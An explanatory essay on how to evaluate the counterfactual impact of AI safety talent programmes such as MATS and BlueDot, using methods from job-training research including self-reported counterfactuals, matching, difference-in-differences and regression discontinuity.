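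Fortson and Schochet (2011), in *Analysis of Associations between Contemporaneous Job Corps Performance Measures and Impact Estimates*, adjusted the ratings of 100 centres for differences in students' backgrounds and local conditions, but the adjusted ratings matched the centres' effects no better. Before the adjustment, 22.6% of students at the top-rated third of centres had finished twelfth grade on arrival, against 17.4% at the bottom-rated third. Allowing for such differences changed the rankings a fair amount. However, the correlation between the ratings and the effect on 1998 earnings was −0.09 before the adjustment and −0.11 after it, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero.

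With about 150 sampled people per centre, each centre's estimated effect contains a lot of chance variation, which pulls these correlations towards zero and could obscure a modest positive relationship. Still, the results offer little support for correcting a fellowship's placement rate by controlling for applicants' CVs, since important differences between people may not appear on a form. Schochet (2014), in *When Do Regression-Adjusted Performance Measures Track Longer-Term Program Impacts*, adds that a rating system can improve services even if it doesn't measure a centre's effect.

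Hong, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Organizational Effectiveness* that a centre's effect depends on the alternatives nearby. An excellent centre in a city full of good courses may add less than a mediocre one with no competitors. To judge how well staff do their jobs, Hong and colleagues compare centres facing similar local conditions, which they infer from the control group's outcomes. That is a fairer way to decide whose contract to renew, but a funder deciding where an extra place would do most good still needs the plain net effect.

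### A reversal, and what produces it

The Job Corps differences are small, but nothing limits how far the two rankings can diverge. Consider two invented fellowships with 100 participants each:

| Out of all 100 participants | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---|---|
| In relevant work afterwards | 80 | 30 |
| Would have been in relevant work anyway | 72 | 10 |
| Net effect on participants | 8 | 20 |

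The 72 and the 10 are shares of all participants, not of those who found work. Programme A has a much higher placement rate, but programme B puts two and a half times as many additional people into the field. If the two cost the same, a funder who chose A for its 80% placement rate would add 12 fewer people to the field.

Subtracting the percentage of participants who would have been placed anyway gives net effects of 80 − 72 = 8 points for the first programme and 30 − 10 = 20 points for the second. The ranking reverses because the first programme leads by 50 points in placements but by 62 points in placements that would have happened anyway. The same reversal occurs whenever the programme with more placements has an even larger lead in its counterfactual rate.

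Programme A's placement rate overstates its effect because its participants were already heading for the outcome. The ranking of the two programmes is wrong because they admit people with different prospects. If those prospects were the same, subtracting the same counterfactual from each placement rate would not change the ranking. AI safety programmes differ a great deal in whom they admit, with some teaching newcomers and others recruiting people about to apply for research jobs.

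Managers can make matters worse by selecting for the target. Heckman and colleagues illustrate this with four equally common types of applicant and a training centre that has room for half of them:

| Type of applicant | True effect | Score on the short-term measure |
|---|---|---|
| Learns well, takes the first job offered | 100 | 50 |
| Learns well, searches longer for a better job | 120 | 20 |
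| Learns less, takes the first job offered | 50 | 50 |
| Learns less, searches longer for a better job | 80 | 10 |

Staff who care only about effects admit the people who learn well, and the average effect is 110 and the average score 35. Once the score determines their budget, they admit those who take the first job offered. The average score rises to 50 and the average effect falls to 75. Their records would look like an improvement, and staff could not detect the damage from them, because everyone admitted has a score of 50, however much they gained. A fellowship whose funding depends on its placement rate has the same reason to prefer applicants who already have a job in sight.

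A programme can look worse or better than it is depending on when its effects are measured. In the first year after assignment, young people offered a place in Job Corps earned $19 a week less than the control group, largely because many of them were still in training. The difference was close to zero in the second year, and they earned $16 a week more in the third and $17 more in the fourth. An evaluator who stopped after a year would have concluded that Job Corps lowered earnings. Fortson and Schochet note that later tax records did not show that the gains lasted, so even a four-year evaluation would have been too optimistic.

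Satisfaction ratings have further problems. One is that satisfied participants may be more likely to answer the survey. Suppose 50 of a course's 100 participants liked it, and 80% of them return the survey, compared with 40% of the rest. The organisers receive 60 replies, 40 of them favourable, and report 67% satisfaction when the true figure is 50%.

Even if every participant answered the survey, it would not show whether the programme helped, because people can like a service that harms them. Someone may enjoy a six-month fellowship and recommend it to all their friends, even though they would otherwise have started a suitable job straight away. Their rating accurately reflects how they felt but contains no information about the job they would have had.

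### When an early measure can stand in for a later one

Few programmes can wait five years for an answer, so evaluators look for a surrogate, the statistical term for an early measure that predicts a later outcome. They still need a comparison group, because they must know the programme's effect on the surrogate before they can predict its effect on the later outcome. The JTPA scores recorded how trainees were doing without subtracting how they would have done without the programme, so the scores' failure does not show that surrogates fail in general.

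Take the invented fellowship from the first section, which raised the share of participants in AI safety work at 18 months from 50% to 70%. Suppose older records show that 80% of people in such work at 18 months are still in the field at five years, and that 20% of the others have joined by then. The predicted share at five years is

with the fellowship: 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.62

without it: 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.50

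so the predicted effect is 12 percentage points. An evaluator could get this figure more than three years early, provided that some demanding assumptions hold.

For the prediction to hold, the fellowship must affect the five-year outcome only by changing who is in the field at 18 months. If it also gives people skills or contacts that help them return later, the prediction is too low. If the 20 additional people only took short placements that the fellowship paid for, they may be less likely to stay than the people in the older records, in which case the prediction is too high. Combining several early measures, such as jobs, further study and publications, makes the prediction less likely to leave out an important way the fellowship affects the outcome.

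The link between the early and later outcomes must also reflect more than differences between people. Committed people are more likely both to have a safety job at 18 months and to stay for five years. Part of the gap between 80% and 20% may therefore reflect commitment, which the fellowship may not have changed. Evaluators can adjust for background, but such adjustments can miss important factors, as with the Job Corps ratings.

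Finally, the older records must still apply to people entering the field today. A retention rate from 2019, when AI safety was a tiny field, may not hold for people entering a much larger one, or for people who enter just before funding falls.

Job Corps provides a rough test of these assumptions. Young people offered a place earned less in the first year because they were training, so a prediction based on the assumption that people who earn more in one year generally earn more later would have wrongly shown the programme reducing their later earnings. Third-year earnings would have predicted the fourth year much better, since the effect was $16 a week in the third year and $17 in the fourth. But they would also have predicted a gain over the following five years, which the tax records did not confirm.

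## Participants' own estimates of what would have happened

An organisation without a comparison group can still ask participants what they would have done without the programme. Their answers are called self-reported counterfactuals. Laura Thomas-Walters's *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), the audit of 17 programmes discussed earlier, reports that every programme that mentions a counterfactual uses self-reported ones.

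Participants' estimates of what would have happened without a programme would be very useful if they were accurate. *Are Participants Good Evaluators?* (Smith, Whalley and Wilcox, 2021) points out that experiments and statistical comparisons take time and money, and that thousands of programmes will never be able to afford a good one. Many of those programmes already survey their participants, so adding a few questions would cost almost nothing.

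### From an answer to a number

Counterfactual questions ask participants to compare what happened with what would have happened without the programme, whereas satisfaction questions ask how good the programme was. The wording of counterfactual questions varies a lot. Some surveys ask only a yes-or-no question about whether the programme helped. Others ask whether an outcome would have happened anyway, with answers such as "possibly" and "probably", or how many months sooner it happened. A few ask for a percentage.

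Percentages are the easiest to use. Suppose the invented fellowship asks each of its 100 fellows how likely they would have been to work in AI safety at 18 months without it. Write p for a fellow's answer and, as before, Y(1) for whether they are in fact doing such work. The estimated net effect on participants is then

average of Y(1) − average of p.

With 70 fellows in the field and an average answer of 50%, the estimated effect is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, which equals the true effect.

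The calculation requires answers from all 100 fellows, including the 30 who are not in the field. In one of the two histories given earlier, the fellowship brought 25 people into the field and put off five who would otherwise have joined. An organiser who surveys only the 70 who are in the field will count the 25 but miss the five, and so will estimate a net effect of 25 people when the true figure is 20, even if everyone answers correctly.

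Someone has to convert verbal answers into probabilities, and "possibly" could reasonably mean 10% or 40%. If a programme reports "possibly" and "probably" as a single category, readers cannot assign their own probability to each.

### The MATS alumni surveys

In its 2024 alumni analysis, MATS asked alumni whether their publication would have happened without the programme. Of the 72 who responded (a 46% response rate), 78% said it "possibly" or "probably" would not have. That figure combines two levels of confidence, so it is not the share of publications that MATS caused. If, using invented values, each "possibly" counts as a 25% chance that the publication depended on MATS, each "probably" as 75%, and every other response as zero, the estimated share could be anywhere from about 20% to 59%, depending on how many respondents chose each answer.

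| How the 78% might divide | Share of respondents' publications credited to MATS |
|---|---|
| All "possibly" | About 20% |
| Half "possibly", half "probably" | 39% |
| All "probably" | About 59% |

The 78% may also be a share of fewer than 72 people, because anyone who has not published cannot say whether their publication depended on MATS.

Ryan Kidd, the director of MATS, quoted the 78% in reply to Thomas-Walters's audit, and said that the figures were two years old and an updated impact analysis was under way. He also argued that the main goal of MATS is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, whether or not they would have got there eventually. In the survey, 10% of alumni thought MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. With the 78%, these figures add up to 102%, which is more than rounding can explain,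 so either some alumni are in two of the groups or MATS calculated the percentages from different groups of people.

Thomas-Walters was more struck that 30% of alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. She argues that people willing to do a research fellowship unpaid are the most likely to have entered the field anyway, so what MATS reports as its effect may instead reflect whom it selects.

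This suspicion is reasonable, but the answer does not show whether it is correct. Alumni were considering a world in which MATS existed but did not pay them, while their counterfactual is a world without MATS. Someone might be willing to work unpaid because they had no other way to get a good mentor. The 30% figure is better evidence about the stipend, since it suggests that most respondents might not have come without one.

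MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025 and received 123 replies. Its page on the results, MATS's *Where do MATS alumni go?*, does not give a response rate or repeat the question about publications, so it cannot be used to update the 78%. It does report which benefits of the programme alumni considered responsible for its effect on them:

| Benefit | Respondents naming it |
|---|---|
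| Greater research or technical skill | 32 |
| Stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from a mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

According to the written summary on the same page, connections and a stronger CV dominate and alumni named skills less often, but in the table skills come first and connections third. The summary would be closer to the truth if it grouped the benefits, since a stronger CV, a reference and connections received 75 mentions between them, against 32 for skills. Some of those 75 mentions will come from the same people, because the column adds up to 126 and only 123 alumni replied.

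Whether fellows gain skills or credentials matters for the field. A fellow who has learned to design experiments can do research they could not do before, while one with a better CV may do the same research they would have done anyway, in a job that another good candidate would otherwise have got.

Another table on the page, which covers the 106 respondents from cohort 4.0 onwards, is harder to believe. It puts 94% of the 18 people whose latest cohort was 8.1 at an AI safety organisation and all of them at a frontier lab, which is possible only if MATS counts the same employers under both headings. The written summary again does not match the table. It puts 50 to 80% or more of respondents at safety organisations, but every cohort in the table is at 83% or higher.

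MATS warns that the survey attracted engaged and successful alumni, and that their explanations are subjective. It suggests treating the results as an upper bound on its impact. This is probably right for outcomes such as jobs and publications, but less clearly so for the net effect. The most successful alumni may also have had the best alternatives, and less successful alumni who did not reply could have gained more from MATS.

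### Alumni who do not answer

In the 2024 survey, more than half of the alumni did not respond. The missing answers can be bounded in the same way as missing placements. Let r be the share who responded, a the share of respondents who agreed with a statement, and q the unknown share of non-respondents who would have agreed. The share of the whole group who agree is

r × a + (1 − r) × q.

For MATS this is 0.46 × 0.78 + 0.54 × q, or about 0.36 + 0.54q, if the 78% applies to all respondents.

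| Non-respondents who would have agreed | Share of all alumni who agree |
|---|---|
| None | 36% |
| Half as many as among respondents (39%) | 57% |
| As many as among respondents (78%) | 78% |
| All | 90% |

The possible range runs from 36% to 90%. It is 54 percentage points wide because 54% of alumni did not respond, so a programme can narrow it without making assumptions only by getting more replies. Reporting 78% for all alumni assumes that non-respondents would have answered the same way as respondents.

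The range gets wider if the answers are converted into publications. With the invented values of 25% for "possibly" and 75% for "probably", the lowest possible figure is 9%, if all the agreeing respondents said "possibly" and no non-respondent would have agreed. The highest is 67%, if all the agreeing respondents said "probably" and every non-respondent would have said the same. These are limits only on what alumni believe. If all of them responded, their beliefs would be known but could still be wrong.

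Neither extreme is plausible, and evaluators can often learn something about non-respondents, for example by comparing their known characteristics with those of respondents. Baobao Zhang and Noemi Dreksler did some of this work after a 2019 survey of AI researchers, according to a member of their team who commented on *2022 AI expert survey results*. If most non-respondents to a fellowship survey turned out to have left the field, the organisers would have good reason to move their estimate towards the bottom of the range.

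ML4Good asks people applying to its bootcamps to commit to completing surveys afterwards, which should reduce non-response. Its 2026 impact assessment adjusts for missing responses by extrapolating from respondents to non-respondents. This is more informative than ignoring the missing alumni, but its accuracy depends on how similar the two groups are after adjusting for what the evaluators know about them. Two alumni with the same degree and job could still differ in how useful they found the bootcamp, and one who found it useless has less reason to complete the survey.

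For *Impact assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Arb Research searched online for information about 101 participants from the fourth to sixth camps, without relying on their replies, because it was worried about response bias. It recorded each person's involvement in AI safety research before and after the camp, identified those whose involvement had increased, and judged whether they would have succeeded without the camp. Online records helped establish what participants did afterwards, but not what they would have done otherwise, so the counterfactual was Arb's guess instead of the participant's. Arb cautioned that the camp draws on people already interested in AI safety, so those who seemed to make a sudden advance may not have needed it.

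### Plans recorded before the course

BlueDot Impact's analysis of its 2022 course also relied on judgement, but unlike most alumni surveys, it could draw on career plans that applicants had described before the course began. To judge who would not have entered the field without the course, BlueDot Impact compared those plans with what people went on to do and read their survey answers. In the body of its post, it credits the course with "most" of the 20 alumni who had shown no prior interest, but in the conclusion it credits the course with all 20.

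Recording plans in advance protects against faulty memory. Someone who now works in AI safety may remember being undecided when their application form shows they had already chosen the field. But a plan is a poor forecast of what would have happened. If a third of the 85 people who already wanted to work in AI safety would have failed to get in on their own, counting them would add 28 people to the 20 that BlueDot claims.

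BlueDot does not give the survey's response rate or the wording of its questions, so readers cannot tell how much of the judgement came from participants and how much from staff. Jamie Bernardi, one of the two people who ran the course, wrote in 2024 that people take a course because they are already interested, so organisers will "never know the counterfactual" (reported by Thomas-Walters). His view is too pessimistic if a programme has rejected applicants it could follow up, but it fairly describes what BlueDot could learn from participants alone.

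### Asking people in the field what influenced them

Coefficient Giving's 2023 survey, discussed earlier, instead asked an open-ended question about people's top four influences, so respondents could name a partner or their own curiosity as easily as a programme. Asya Bergal describes this survey and a similar one from 2020 in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*.

After university groups, the most common answers in 2023 were the careers organisation 80,000 Hours (20%), the EAG and EAGx conferences (12%) and Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing (11%). Only six of the 329 respondents named MATS and five named BlueDot's online course. The answers mainly concern influences from 2020 to 2022, when both programmes were new, and a small programme cannot influence many people. The low counts therefore do not mean that the programmes had little effect on their participants.

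The question is also about importance, which is not quite the same as counterfactual effect. A person might correctly name a university group as a major influence and still believe they would have joined the field through a friend or a book. Someone else might owe their job entirely to a chance conversation and not think to list it. Importance and counterfactual effect overlap, but the survey does not show by how much.

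Bergal acknowledges other weaknesses. Her team found some respondents through organisations that do capacity-building work, which might tend to know people who like them. Respondents also knew that the survey came from a funder of many of these programmes, which could have made the programmes come to mind more easily. The team tried to correct for some of this in its own use of the data, but the percentages in her article are based on the uncorrected answers.

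### Checking the answers against experiments

To test whether participants can estimate a programme's effect on them, researchers need to know its actual effect from a randomised trial. Few researchers have run this test. When Smith and colleagues published their book in 2021, they knew of only three such studies, two of them inspired by their own work.

In *Are Program Participants Good Evaluators?*, Smith, Whalley and Wilcox (2006) based their longest-running test on the trial of JTPA, the US job training scheme whose centres were paid by results. Around 18 months after random assignment, interviewers asked people in the treatment group whether they had taken part in the scheme and, if so, whether it had helped them get a job or do better in one. The researchers counted yes to both questions as favourable and any other response as unfavourable.

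They then estimated the programme's effect on each person to compare with that person's answer. They used the same two approaches as the study of JTPA's performance measures, one based on subgroups and the other on ranks. Both sets of estimates had little relationship to what participants said.

However, whether people said the training had helped did depend on how much their earnings had risen since before the programme, how they were doing in the job market and what type of training they had received. Smith and colleagues explain this by comparing participants to "lay scientists", a term from psychology for people who reason about causes without a scientist's methods. Some compare their lives before and after the programme and forget what else changed in the meantime. Others apply a general belief to their own case, such as the belief that an expensive service must do more good than a cheap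 one.

A fellow who compares their career before and after an AI safety fellowship may credit the fellowship with a job that the field's growth would have created anyway. Fellows may also assume that a selective, intensive programme with a famous mentor must have changed their career. If their answers reflected only these two habits, programmes would score well in surveys for having successful alumni and an impressive format, which funders can see without a survey.

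A more charitable explanation is that participants and economists were estimating different things. The economists measured earnings and employment over a fixed period. Participants may have been thinking of other benefits, or a different period, and could have been right by their own standards. The yes-or-no format also limits how closely the answers can follow the size of the effect, since a person whose earnings rose by $50 because of the training and one whose earnings rose by $5,000 would both correctly answer yes. The economists' estimates for individuals also contain a lot of error, which would make any real relationship look weaker.

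Two further experiments in the 2021 book help separate these explanations. In the National Supported Work Demonstration, another US employment experiment, Smith and colleagues again found essentially no relationship between participants' answers and the estimated effects. In Jobs First, a welfare programme in Connecticut, they found a modest positive relationship, particularly among older participants. They suspect that the Jobs First question was better worded. If so, the problem is partly the wording, and programmes could get better answers by improving it. Overall, though, the book concludes that existing measures give little reason for confidence.

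A study of business owners in Nigeria used much more precise questions. The owners had entered YouWiN!, a national business plan competition that attracted almost 24,000 applications in its first year, according to a World Bank article. The organisers trained the best 6,000 applicants and gave 1,200 of them awards averaging $50,000. They chose 729 of the winners by lottery, so the applicants who lost the lottery formed a control group.

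McKenzie (2018), in *Can Business Owners Form Accurate Counterfactuals?*, asked the winners what would have happened if they had lost, and the losers what would have happened if they had won. Each estimated the percentage chance that they would be running a firm, how many employees they would have, and their monthly sales. Asking for specific figures removes most of the vagueness in a question like the JTPA one, and McKenzie could check the answers against what happened to the other group.

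The losers were reasonably accurate about the large effect that winning would have had on their chance of running a firm, but both winners and losers overestimated how much winning increased the size of a firm. *Identifying and Spurring High-Growth Entrepreneurship* (McKenzie, 2015) reports that winning raised the likelihood of having ten or more workers by over 20 percentage points. Participants' answers also did not show which kinds of participants had gained most.

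Participants gave better estimates in another trial, which offered young women either a business franchise or a cash grant. Brudevold-Newman, Jakiela and colleagues (2017) describe the women's beliefs about how the two offers affected their occupations as "remarkably accurate". As in the Nigerian study, the accurate answers were about something concrete, in this case their work.

These studies give a little support to asking participants questions such as "how likely is it that you would be working in AI safety today?", because the outcome is concrete and people usually know what else they were considering. Questions about whether a fellowship improved someone's research, or how many more papers they wrote because of it, are more like the questions about firm size that business owners got wrong. None of the studies tested researchers or policy staff, so the comparison is only a rough guide.

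McKenzie's finding on who gained most is a bigger problem for funders. If participants can't tell which of them gained most, there is little reason to expect their answers to rank the better of two fellowships first. A funder could tolerate answers that were all too high by the same amount, because the most effective programme would still rank first.

Programmes could easily improve their surveys by borrowing from these studies. They could name one outcome and one date, ask for a percentage, and put the question to every participant, including those who left the field. Asking the same question in the application form would give them a forecast made before the programme could affect anyone's memory. They could also ask rejected applicants, as McKenzie did, what they would be doing if they had got in.

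### Mechanisms and rare large effects

Even if participants are poor at estimating a number, they often know things about their own careers that nobody else does. Bergal collected an account from Neel Nanda, a senior researcher at Google DeepMind, who expected at university to go into finance. A call with 80,000 Hours persuaded him that he was being too much of a perfectionist about AI safety and should just find out more, and his adviser put him in touch with people in the field. He already knew some of them but hadn't contacted them. An evaluator who counted the introductions would have missed this, and might have advised 80,000 Hours to build a larger list of contacts when Nanda needed encouragement.

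Other accounts show how small events can affect a career. Gabriel Wu, who now works on alignment at OpenAI, says students in Harvard's AI safety group kept reminding him to apply for things, which made him much more likely to attend a bootcamp. Max Nadeau was offered a job teaching at a retreat, with three weeks to learn the material. He planned to stay in the Bay Area for three days but stayed for six weeks, and the teaching led to an internship. These stories are useful to organisers because they describe repeatable actions. They can also help an evaluator decide which steps in a theory of change to examine first.

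Bergal chose the accounts from people she considers successful, and used the AI model Claude to summarise most of their histories. The accounts leave out students who received the same reminders but went into other careers, such as dentistry, so they show that these things can happen but not how often.

Surveys can also reveal rare but large effects. Suppose one fellow in a hundred starts an important organisation because of a fellowship. In a comparison of employment rates, that effect counts as one percentage point, the same as if the person had taken a junior job. A study of a few hundred people would probably not detect a difference that small. The founder's answer to an open survey question can reveal the case within a year or two.

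Marius Hobbhahn, the Apollo founder, says his organisation "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS" because the programme gave him time to develop a research agenda and run experiments, and because he found the first members of his team there. An evaluator could check much of this by asking those people when they met him and what else they had planned to do. Their confirmation would make his claim more credible than a survey answer of "probably", although it could not rule out that he would have found another team elsewhere.

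Jesse Hoogland, of the research organisation Timaeus, gave a more modest answer in the material Kidd quoted. He thought Timaeus's research agenda would probably have emerged without MATS, but more than a year later. He could have claimed more if he had only wanted to please the organisers, so the difference between the two founders' answers suggests that at least some alumni consider the question seriously.

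Even an accurate account from a founder does not show how much credit each programme deserves. Hobbhahn also says that personal grants removed his worries about money and that philanthropic funding gave Apollo its starting capital. If Apollo needed all three of the grants, MATS and the starting capital, the funders of each can truthfully say that Apollo would not exist without their support. Adding up their claims would count Apollo three times.

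## Comparing admitted and rejected applicants

AI safety fellowships reject most applicants, and these rejected applicants make a better comparison group than students who never applied. They wanted the same training at the same time as the admitted applicants, and the programme already has their application forms. An evaluator can find many of their later jobs and papers online without a survey.

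The simplest design compares the shares of admitted and rejected applicants who are working in AI safety some time later. For the difference to equal the programme's effect, the two groups must have had the same average prospects without it: E[Y(0) | D = 1] = E[Y(0) | D = 0], where D = 1 now means admitted and D = 0 means rejected. But selectors look for people who will do well, and if they have any skill at it, the people they admit would have done better than those they reject even without the programme.

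Application forms contain some of the information that selectors use. MATS used them to predict which of its fellows would later publish a paper. When comparing a fellow who published with one who did not, its method gave the one who published a higher predicted chance 72 to 78% of the time, depending on the cohort. Those figures are probably too high, because MATS tested the predictions on the same small cohorts it had used to make them. But they cover only people whom mentors had already chosen, and the forms may predict publication better across the whole pool of applicants.

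A raw comparison will usually make a fellowship look better than it is, because admitted applicants have a head start. If they still did no better than rejected applicants, there would be good reason to doubt the programme.

### Matching similar people

An evaluator can reduce the bias by comparing people with similar backgrounds. In the invented fellowship from the first section, 70 of 100 fellows and 30 of 100 students of similar age went into AI safety, and the true effect was 20 percentage points. Suppose the fellows were much more likely to have already done a safety project:

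| Background | Fellows | Students | Students later in AI safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had done a safety project | 60 | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Had not | 40 | 80 | 20 (25%) |

If the students had the same mix of backgrounds as the fellows, 40% of them (0.60 × 0.50 + 0.40 × 0.25) would have gone into the field. The estimated effect falls from 40 points to 30, so matching on background alone removes half of the selection bias. The remaining 10 points of bias come from unrecorded differences, such as how much each person wanted to work in the field.

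Exact matches are hard to find when applicants are compared on ten or twenty characteristics, so evaluators often match on the propensity score, the probability that someone with given characteristics takes part. Two people with the same score may have different backgrounds, but the matched groups should have similar backgrounds on average.

Matching relies on two assumptions, which *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) discusses in detail. The first, unconfoundedness, is that participation is as good as random among people with the same recorded characteristics. The second, overlap, is that the comparison group contains people who resemble the participants. A fellowship's admissions process can violate both, because mentors may choose applicants based on interviews that left no record, and there may be no rejected applicants who resemble the strongest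 admitted ones.

### LaLonde's test

In 1986 the economist Robert LaLonde tested whether methods like these could reproduce the result of an experiment. He used the National Supported Work programme, which gave people with very poor job prospects up to 12 months of training and assigned the places at random. He kept the trained group but replaced the control group with people from two national surveys. A reliable method would still have given roughly the same answer as the experiment.

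According to the experiment, training raised 1978 earnings by about $886 for men and $851 for women. LaLonde tried seven regression methods on six survey-based comparison groups. The estimates varied widely, and many were large and negative, so a programme that had raised earnings appeared to have lowered them. Testing how well each model fitted the data was little help in choosing between the models.

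The figures for men show how different the survey samples were:

| Group | Men | Average earnings in 1975 | Married | Left high school early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 297 | $3,070 | 17% | 73% |
| Experimental control group | 425 | $3,030 | 16% | 81% |
| Current Population Survey | 15,922 | $13,650 | 71% | 30% |
| Panel Study of Income Dynamics | 2,490 | $19,060 | 87% | 31% |

Thirteen years later, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a more hopeful conclusion. They used only the men whose 1974 earnings were also known and matched them to survey members by propensity score. Their estimates came close to the experimental effect for these men, which was $1,794. They credited this to discarding the many survey members who did not resemble the trainees.

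Imbens and Xu reanalysed LaLonde's data with newer methods, which gave similar estimates once they had ensured overlap. But all of these methods assume unconfoundedness, so if that assumption fails, they can all give similar wrong estimates. Imbens and Xu therefore ran placebo tests, which estimate the programme's "effect" on something it cannot have changed, such as earnings before the training began. A result other than zero means the groups still differ in some important way. The placebo results generally did not support unconfoundedness, so Dehejia and Wahba's success may have been partly luck.

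Imbens and Xu conclude that non-experimental methods can sometimes reproduce experimental results. These methods should be more likely to work for a fellowship that uses its own rejected applicants as the comparison group, since they resemble its fellows much more closely than a sample of employed Americans resembled LaLonde's trainees. An evaluator could also easily run a placebo test by matching applicants on education and work experience, then checking whether the admitted ones had already published more papers before they applied. If they had, a similar gap after the fellowship would be little evidence that the fellowship caused it.

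### Measuring change in both groups

Difference-in-differences compares how much each group changed over the same period:

effect = (participants after − participants before) − (others after − others before)

Subtracting the starting levels removes any difference between the groups that stays constant, even if nobody recorded it. The method assumes parallel trends, meaning that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the programme.

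Suppose 10% of the invented fellows and 5% of the students were doing some safety work at the start. The share then rose by 60 points to 70% among the fellows and by 25 points to 30% among the students. The difference between these increases gives an estimate of 35 points. The true effect is still 20 points, because even without the fellowship the fellows' share would have risen by 40 points to 50%, more than the students' share did.

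This is likely to happen in practice, because people tend to apply for a fellowship when they have just decided to change careers. Evaluations of job training often show the same bias for a different reason. People sign up after a drop in their earnings, which economists call the Ashenfelter dip. Their earnings would have partly recovered anyway, so the training looks more effective than it is.

The closest published example concerns EAGx conferences, regional meetings for effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good. In 2024 Fodor and Tidmarsh, two organisers of the 2023 Australian conference, published a comparison of attendees with people on a mailing list who had not attended. They surveyed attendees before the conference and six months after it, and found little sign of a lasting effect on the attitudes and behaviour they asked about.

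Attendees already had more friends in the movement and went to more events than the comparison group. Difference-in-differences allows for different starting levels, so this does not rule out the method, though one reader thought it did. A bigger problem is that attendees may have had less room to change, since someone who already goes to every event cannot go to more, and this would hide a benefit. About 40% of attendees also dropped out before the second survey, and few of the non-attendees who were contacted replied.

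The study was too small to rule out a useful effect. With 38 attendees and 40 others, its statistical power, or chance of detecting a real effect, was about 23% for a difference of 0.2 points on the survey's scales, according to a reader's calculation. Raising that to the usual target of 80% would take around 200 people in each group. A difference of 0.2 could mean that a fifth of attendees moved up one level on a scale, for example from taking some action monthly to taking it weekly, and many organisers would be pleased with that.

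The organisation behind the conferences replied that it mainly hopes for a few large career changes, which a survey of average attitudes would miss. Fodor and Tidmarsh had considered a closer comparison group, people who were accepted but did not attend. One conference produced too few of them, though several years of conferences might produce enough.

### Just above and just below a cutoff

A regression discontinuity design compares applicants just above and just below a programme's admission cutoff. If the cutoff is 70 points, an applicant who scored 71 probably differs little from one who scored 69, but only the first is admitted. Rejected applicants who scored just below the cutoff are called near-miss applicants.

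The evaluator plots a later outcome against the application score, fits a line on each side of the cutoff and measures the gap between the two lines at the cutoff. The evaluator needs the lines because higher scorers may do slightly better even within a narrow range of scores. A wider range includes more people, which makes the estimate more precise, but the estimate then depends more on the lines having the right shape.

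Many cutoffs do not fully decide who gets in. Some people above them decline, and some below them get in by another route. The estimator then divides the jump in outcomes by the jump in admissions:

effect at the cutoff = (Y₊ − Y₋) / (D₊ − D₋)

Y₊ and Y₋ are the average outcomes as scores approach the cutoff from above and from below, and D₊ and D₋ are the corresponding shares of applicants who take part. If everyone above the cutoff takes part and nobody below it does, the denominator is 1 and the effect equals the jump in outcomes. Suppose instead that 90% of applicants just above the cutoff take part and 62% later work in AI safety, compared with 10% and 50% of applicants just below it. The 12-point jump in outcomes comes from the 80% whose participation depended on the cutoff, so the effect on them is 0.12 / 0.80 = 0.15, or 15 percentage points.

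The main assumption is that applicants' prospects without the programme would change smoothly across the cutoff. This is much easier to believe than unconfoundedness, but it can fail if, for example, staff who know the cutoff raise a favourite's score from 69 to 70. An evaluator can look for an unusual cluster of applicants just above the cutoff and run a placebo test to see whether earlier achievements also jump there. When the cutoff does not fully decide admission, the evaluator must also assume that crossing it affects outcomes only through participation and never causes anyone to lose a place they would otherwise have had.

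Selective research grants resemble fellowships, and several researchers have studied what happens to applicants who just miss a grant. *Getting funded in a highly fluctuating environment* describes how Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018) analysed the scores of applicants for early-career funding in the Netherlands. According to *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, winners just above the threshold later received more than twice as much funding as applicants just below it. Winners had more resources to apply for further grants, and some rejected applicants stopped competing.

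Comparing admitted applicants with those who narrowly missed admission can overstate what a programme adds. The counterfactual is usually a world without the programme, whereas the rejected applicants applied to it and were turned down. If rejection discourages people from entering AI safety, it widens the gap between the two groups, and the comparison wrongly counts this harm to the rejected applicants as a benefit to the admitted ones.

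Discouragement can also make a programme look less effective than it is. *Early-career setback and future career impact* raises the possibility that early failure drives out less determined researchers, leaving a group that goes on to do unusually well. An evaluator who compared only people still in the field would then be comparing fellows of all kinds with the most persistent near-miss applicants. To avoid this, the evaluator has to count everyone who applied, including those who left.

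Applicants who win funding may also go on to raise more money without producing more research. *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that UK researchers who won an early grant later brought in more research income, but found no other difference in academic output overall. However, women who won improved their citations and influence more than women who didn't. A fellowship could similarly help people win the next fellowship without improving their research, and a study that counted only later positions would miss this.

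### Two cutoffs at MATS

MATS used a central application score for the first time in 2026, so its summer round suits this design. The detailed figures come from an analysis dated 10 May 2026 that has no named author or publisher and is not on MATS's main website. It is most likely an internal MATS document, because it uses application scores and mentor ratings that probably only MATS holds and includes recommendations for the next round. MATS's *Summer 2026*, the official programme page, confirms that there were places for 120 fellows with 100 mentors and that applicants went through several stages, but gives no applicant or waitlist numbers. The analysis also refers to instructions for an AI coding assistant, and its text sometimes contradicts its tables, which are more reliable.

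MATS describes about 600 people reaching the mentors, but the exact counts in MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* are higher:

| Stage | Applicants |
|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 |
| Passed the initial screen | 1,991 |
| Reached the mentors | 804 |
| Tested, interviewed or otherwise taken further by a mentor | 519 |
| Ranked by at least one mentor | 189 |
| Offered a place | 126 |
| Put on the waiting list | 63 |

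The cut from 1,991 applicants to 804 depended largely on a score. For the empirical track, which attracted 1,683 of the applicants, the score was 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills, and a language model graded the materials. An automated score makes it harder for staff to move a favoured applicant above the cutoff.

Unfortunately, passing this cutoff did little to an applicant's chance of a place. MATS's *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* divides the empirical applicants into fifths by score:

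| Fifth of applicants | Reached the mentors | Ranked by a mentor |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 16% | 1% |
| Second | 30% | 3% |
| Middle | 31% | 3% |
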